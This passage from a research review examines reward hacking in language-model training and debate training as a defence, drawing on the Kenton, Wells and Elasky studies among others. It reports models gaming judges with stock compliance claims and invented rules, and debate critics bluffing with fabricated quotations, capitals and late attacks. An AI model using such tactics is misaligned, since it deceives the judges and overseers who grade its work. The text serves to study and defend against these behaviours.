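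Wang, Shi and colleagues found that distillation on its own scored lower than direct reinforcement learning on all three of their datasets when Qwen3-32B graded the answers. But Qwen3-32B was also the judge used to train the reinforcement-learning policies. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and required evidence, distillation scored higher on science, by 0.705 to 0.651 for the larger Qwen model and 0.642 to 0.620 for the smaller one. Some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning on science may therefore have been undeserved credit from the judge used in training, although the two judges also differ in other ways.

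Distillation followed by reinforcement learning has the most direct evidence of any training change that it reduces compliance claims, because few of the resulting answers contained the flagged phrases. Choosing better examples for fine-tuning looks less promising. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the teacher write eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, then fine-tuned policies on either the four highest-scoring answers to each question or the four lowest-scoring. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers didn't count compliance claims in this test, and a judge that rewards such claims might select more of them. They don't report trying a simpler filter that deletes the claims from the teacher's answers before fine-tuning.

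Developers can also penalise a policy for drifting from its starting model, but this didn't prevent hacking in the Meta and Yale study. The penalty limits all changes to the policy, whether good or bad, and adding one stock sentence to each answer may be a smaller change than learning to write better answers.

### Noticing when a run goes wrong

Early detection could preserve more quality than some of these defences. In the 8-billion-parameter science run of *Rubric Dropout*, the policy trained on the full rubric reached 67.5% with the stronger judge before it declined. With 50% dropout, the policy averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600. A developer who stopped training at the peak and kept that checkpoint would have had a better model than dropout produced, although picking the best of many checkpoints by the same judge's score slightly overstates its quality. The stronger judge cost about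 twenty times as much as the training judge, but it only had to grade a test set every 20 steps.

This approach fails if the policy misleads both judges, as the Llama policy did with its invented rule. A model can also look for signs of hacking directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues used an agent that reads training logs. Such an agent can be tested on CHERRL because its biases were planted and are therefore known, unlike those in ordinary training runs. The audit of CARE's decisions measured how often independent graders agreed with them. This helps spot false alarms but may reveal less about hacks that CARE's judge never noticed.

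Counting phrases is a crude but easy way to detect compliance claims. The search that Wang, Shi and colleagues ran doesn't depend on any judge's opinion, so an answer can't avoid detection by being persuasive. It will miss new wordings and flag some harmless sentences. It should remain more informative if developers keep it out of the reward, because penalizing particular phrases can train the policy to use others.

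## Defences: training with an opponent who answers back

A judge that reads only the policy's answer has to notice a missing step or a false claim without help. Debate training adds a critic, which earns reward when the judge decides that the answer is wrong. If the policy skips a step but declares its solution verified, the critic can earn reward by pointing out the missing step. But the critic, like the policy, learns from the judge's verdicts, so it may also learn to mislead the judge.

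### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate game as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. In this zero-sum game, two players each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The debate is only needed during training. Afterwards, developers can use the model's first answer by itself.

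The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a player gives a count of the primes below a million. The judge can't check the total, so the player must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, a check that a player with true counts will pass whichever halves the opponent picked.

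Without an opponent, training favours the answer $a$ that gets the highest score $J(a)$ from the judge. With an opponent that always finds the most damaging critique $c$, it favours

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

A boast may raise $J(a)$, but it shouldn't help much here if a critique can expose it.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Most of the successful lies passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. The honest player therefore couldn't refute the lie by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line.

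Unlike the players, who couldn't fake a pixel, a model can invent a quotation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the central assumption holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters better than themselves at persuasion and deception. In an early training experiment with text, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. But the judge did about as well when two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so the value of refutation remained unclear.

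### DeepMind's version

Kenton and colleagues used a shorter game. A solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic writes one critique, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes accept the answer, the solver earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$. For example, if six of the eight votes accept it, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The same policy plays both roles under different instructions, and training on either role updates the same parameters.

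In the original proposal, the players choose what to argue and may agree, but DeepMind's critic loses reward whenever it persuades the judge that a solution is right. One version of its instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critic often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end. Critics told to argue against every solution learned the same behaviour.

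### What adding a critic changed

In the single-player runs, the judge became steadily less reliable and accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge's reliability held for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on held-out problems averaged 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

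$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent. They also combined four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and did only one run that trained on the correct answers.

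The levelling off matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With debate, training past the peak would have reduced accuracy much less.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. They don't report a single-player run with the same reductions, in which the solver might also have taken longer to exploit the judge.

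Unlike in the single-player runs, the solver's late answers did not imitate the judge or a satisfied critic. This may be because a real critique now followed the solution and would immediately contradict a passage in which the critic "can't find flaws". The solver still relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

In a published example from this stage, a critique worked as intended. After a simple substitution, the problem concerns three positive numbers whose product is 1. The numbers and their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task is to minimise the product of two sums, that of the numbers and that of their reciprocals. If the numbers add up to $E$, this product is $E(8-E)$. The policy found a lower limit for $E$ of about 3.62 and assumed that $E$ could reach it, which gave a product of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that at this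 value the cubic equation whose roots should be the three numbers has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer.

The correct minimum is $22\sqrt{11}-57$, or about 15.97, so the policy's answer was less than 1% too low. The judge tried several approaches and never found the right value, but it could confirm that the critic's objection was sound. In another example, the critic objected to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate behaviour, so they don't indicate how often critiques were sound.

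Critics in the standard runs also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example over whether a number had to be real. This sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

### When the policy answers its critic

In a longer version of the game, the policy writes a rebuttal before the judge votes, so it answers an actual objection, as authors do in peer review. Its instructions are to argue as hard as it can against the critique, but not to "state the outcome of the debate or recommend a winner", which rules out some of the imitated verdicts seen in the single-player runs. The judge's instructions warn that the policy will defend its solution even if the solution is wrong, and that only the original answer counts.

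In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal brought no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped the weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning. The weakened judge stayed most reliable when it read both a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. The policy's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and only a critique.

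The arguments got worse. Without a rebuttal, the critic paired with the weakened judge relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. The real errors it found were almost always copying mistakes. The critic still bluffed when the solver could rebut it, and the solver responded with capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic. But the judge's short replies now focused on mathematical details.

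The published example of a rebuttal is milder. The problem gives $y=\tfrac{3}{4}x$ and $x^y=y^x$ and asks for a number derived from $x+y$. The policy solved it correctly. The critic didn't identify an error but asked the judge to examine a passage that used a derivative to explain how $x$ and $y$ could differ. The policy replied that the critic "misrepresents my argument", repeated the derivative and called the critique baseless.

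The disputed passage wasn't needed for the answer, since substituting $y=\tfrac{3}{4}x$ and taking logarithms gives $x=(4/3)^4$. The judge accepted the answer in four sentences that didn't mention the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues say the rebuttal enabled the correct verdict, but they don't report how the judge would have voted without it. A deletion test on the rebuttals would show how many votes they changed, and whether those changes favoured correct answers.

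### Better verdicts with worse rhetoric

The way DeepMind trained the turns may explain part of this. For each problem, the software picks one turn at random and has the policy write several versions of it, keeping the earlier turns fixed. When the software picks the rebuttal, the solution is already right or wrong, so the policy can only learn to win the vote. An accusation that saves a wrong solution gets the same reward as a good explanation that saves a right one. When the software picks the first turn, the solutions can differ in correctness, so the reward can favour the right ones. A single run can therefore improve the solutions while making the rebuttals more aggressive.

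The judge may also benefit from a dispute in which both players argue dishonestly. If both write in capitals, the capitals no longer favour one side. If one invents a quotation, a rebuttal can prompt the judge to check it against the solution, which is easy to do. Kenton and colleagues don't test either explanation.

In one experiment, the critic was told to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. It invented errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts suffered, but the solver's accuracy in mathematics still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

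The DeepMind team accepts some dishonesty from the critic for this reason. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the solver's first answer when the model is in use. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is true. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the solutions improve. They are less comfortable with its use of capital letters and its demands for a particular verdict, which they describe as an apparent attempt to hack the judge.

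The policy keeps what it learned from writing the later turns even after they are discarded. The critic and the solver share parameters, so a policy that earns reward for fabricated quotations in one role might fabricate in another. That would work against the team's main reason for pursuing debate training, which is to stop rewarded misbehaviour from spreading into a model's general conduct. The team reports no test of whether the policy became less honest outside the debate.

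### Length limits and the last word

The critic had a much greater advantage in preliminary runs, which set no limit on the length of critiques. Its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long text. They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess, but did not limit the hidden reasoning. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but accuracy stayed stable.

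The limit may also exclude useful criticism, as the rule about bright pixels did. A critic can explain in 100 words that an equation has too few roots, but may need more to explain a subtle error in a long proof. The researchers expect that debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, but with looser restrictions. With the weaker of their two judges, Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose more with a critic than without one, though less than with verified answers. The judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

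The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version of the game, it often approved the solution at first and then attacked it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver's accuracy can rise while its judge gets worse, because training compares answers to the same problem with one another. In an invented example, 70% of answers are right, and a judge without a critic accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. A harsh critic lowers these rates to 60% and 15%. The judge's verdicts are then correct 67.5% of the time, down from 78%, but the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers grows from 40 points to 45, so the solver still gains by being right.

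Several differences could explain why the judge did better at DeepMind. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly 550 words, so their critic had far more room to overwhelm the judge. Their critic also always spoke last, while DeepMind's spoke last only when there was no rebuttal. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic rewarded only for rejections would then have few real errors to find, so it has more to gain by attacking correct solutions. On DeepMind's harder problems, more than a quarter of the solver's answers were wrong even at its peak.

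No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The DeepMind runs without a word limit suggest that length is important, but accuracy collapsed in those runs, whereas it kept rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. They report results from a single random seed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also describe misaligned incentives in a different debate game played by language models, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

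### Critics that nobody trained

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a judge before any training. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for its own view. The critic was not rewarded for disagreeing.

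The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. They also examined the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution itself instead of summarising what the players said.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
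| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it read. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Because the critic's advantage disappeared in the same pairings where the judge's checking weakened, the experiment can't show which matters more.

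Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the comparison condition, only the solver argued, and Elasky and colleagues found that this made judges more likely to agree with the solver whether or not it was right. A policy exploits this effect when it argues with its grader.

Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. This agrees with DeepMind's result for the standard judge. Rebuttals helped DeepMind's weakened judge, but this isn't necessarily a contradiction, because DeepMind's critic had learned to bluff. The critics in the untrained debates approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

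Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and warn that a policy trained on them might not improve. Their condition may explain why debate became useful as DeepMind's training progressed. Once the policy had overtaken the judge in mathematics, the critic probably knew more than the judge too. The later *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. DeepMind's weakened judge fits that description less well, because it benefited from debate even though it could hardly solve the problems.

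The research group Arcadia Alignment tried to approximate training without changing any parameters. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The team then calculated what would happen if the solution, critique and rebuttal were each the best of several attempts, as scored by a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, the rebuttal raised approval but lowered accuracy.

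Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no measurable difference. If this held in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid rewarding a model for learning to bluff. But DeepMind's preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs without a critic. The two results may differ because choosing the best of up to 20 attempts puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run does. During a full run, the policy can learn a fixed critic's weaknesses as well as the judge's. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic might matter only under stronger pressure.

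### Persuading a judge of the truth

A critic may recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, using the correct answers to score it. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to stick to its initial judgement. This task was harder than the critic's usual one because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

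When the judge rules on a solution's final answer, exposing a real mistake in the solution doesn't settle the verdict, because the answer can still be right. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the solver and critic shared each batch. Giving them separate parameters might stop one role from interfering with the other, but it would double the memory required.

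All of DeepMind's debate training used mathematics, where a calculation can settle many disputes. In theory, a critic could also be good at checking compliance claims in rubric training. If a policy claims to give a derivation but doesn't, the critic can point out the omission and the judge can check. But a critic rewarded for every rejected criterion could also complain that a clear explanation is incomplete or a necessary warning is too vague, and no calculation would refute it. Kenton and colleagues propose extending debate to such tasks with a stronger judge as the reference check, though a policy might mislead that judge too.
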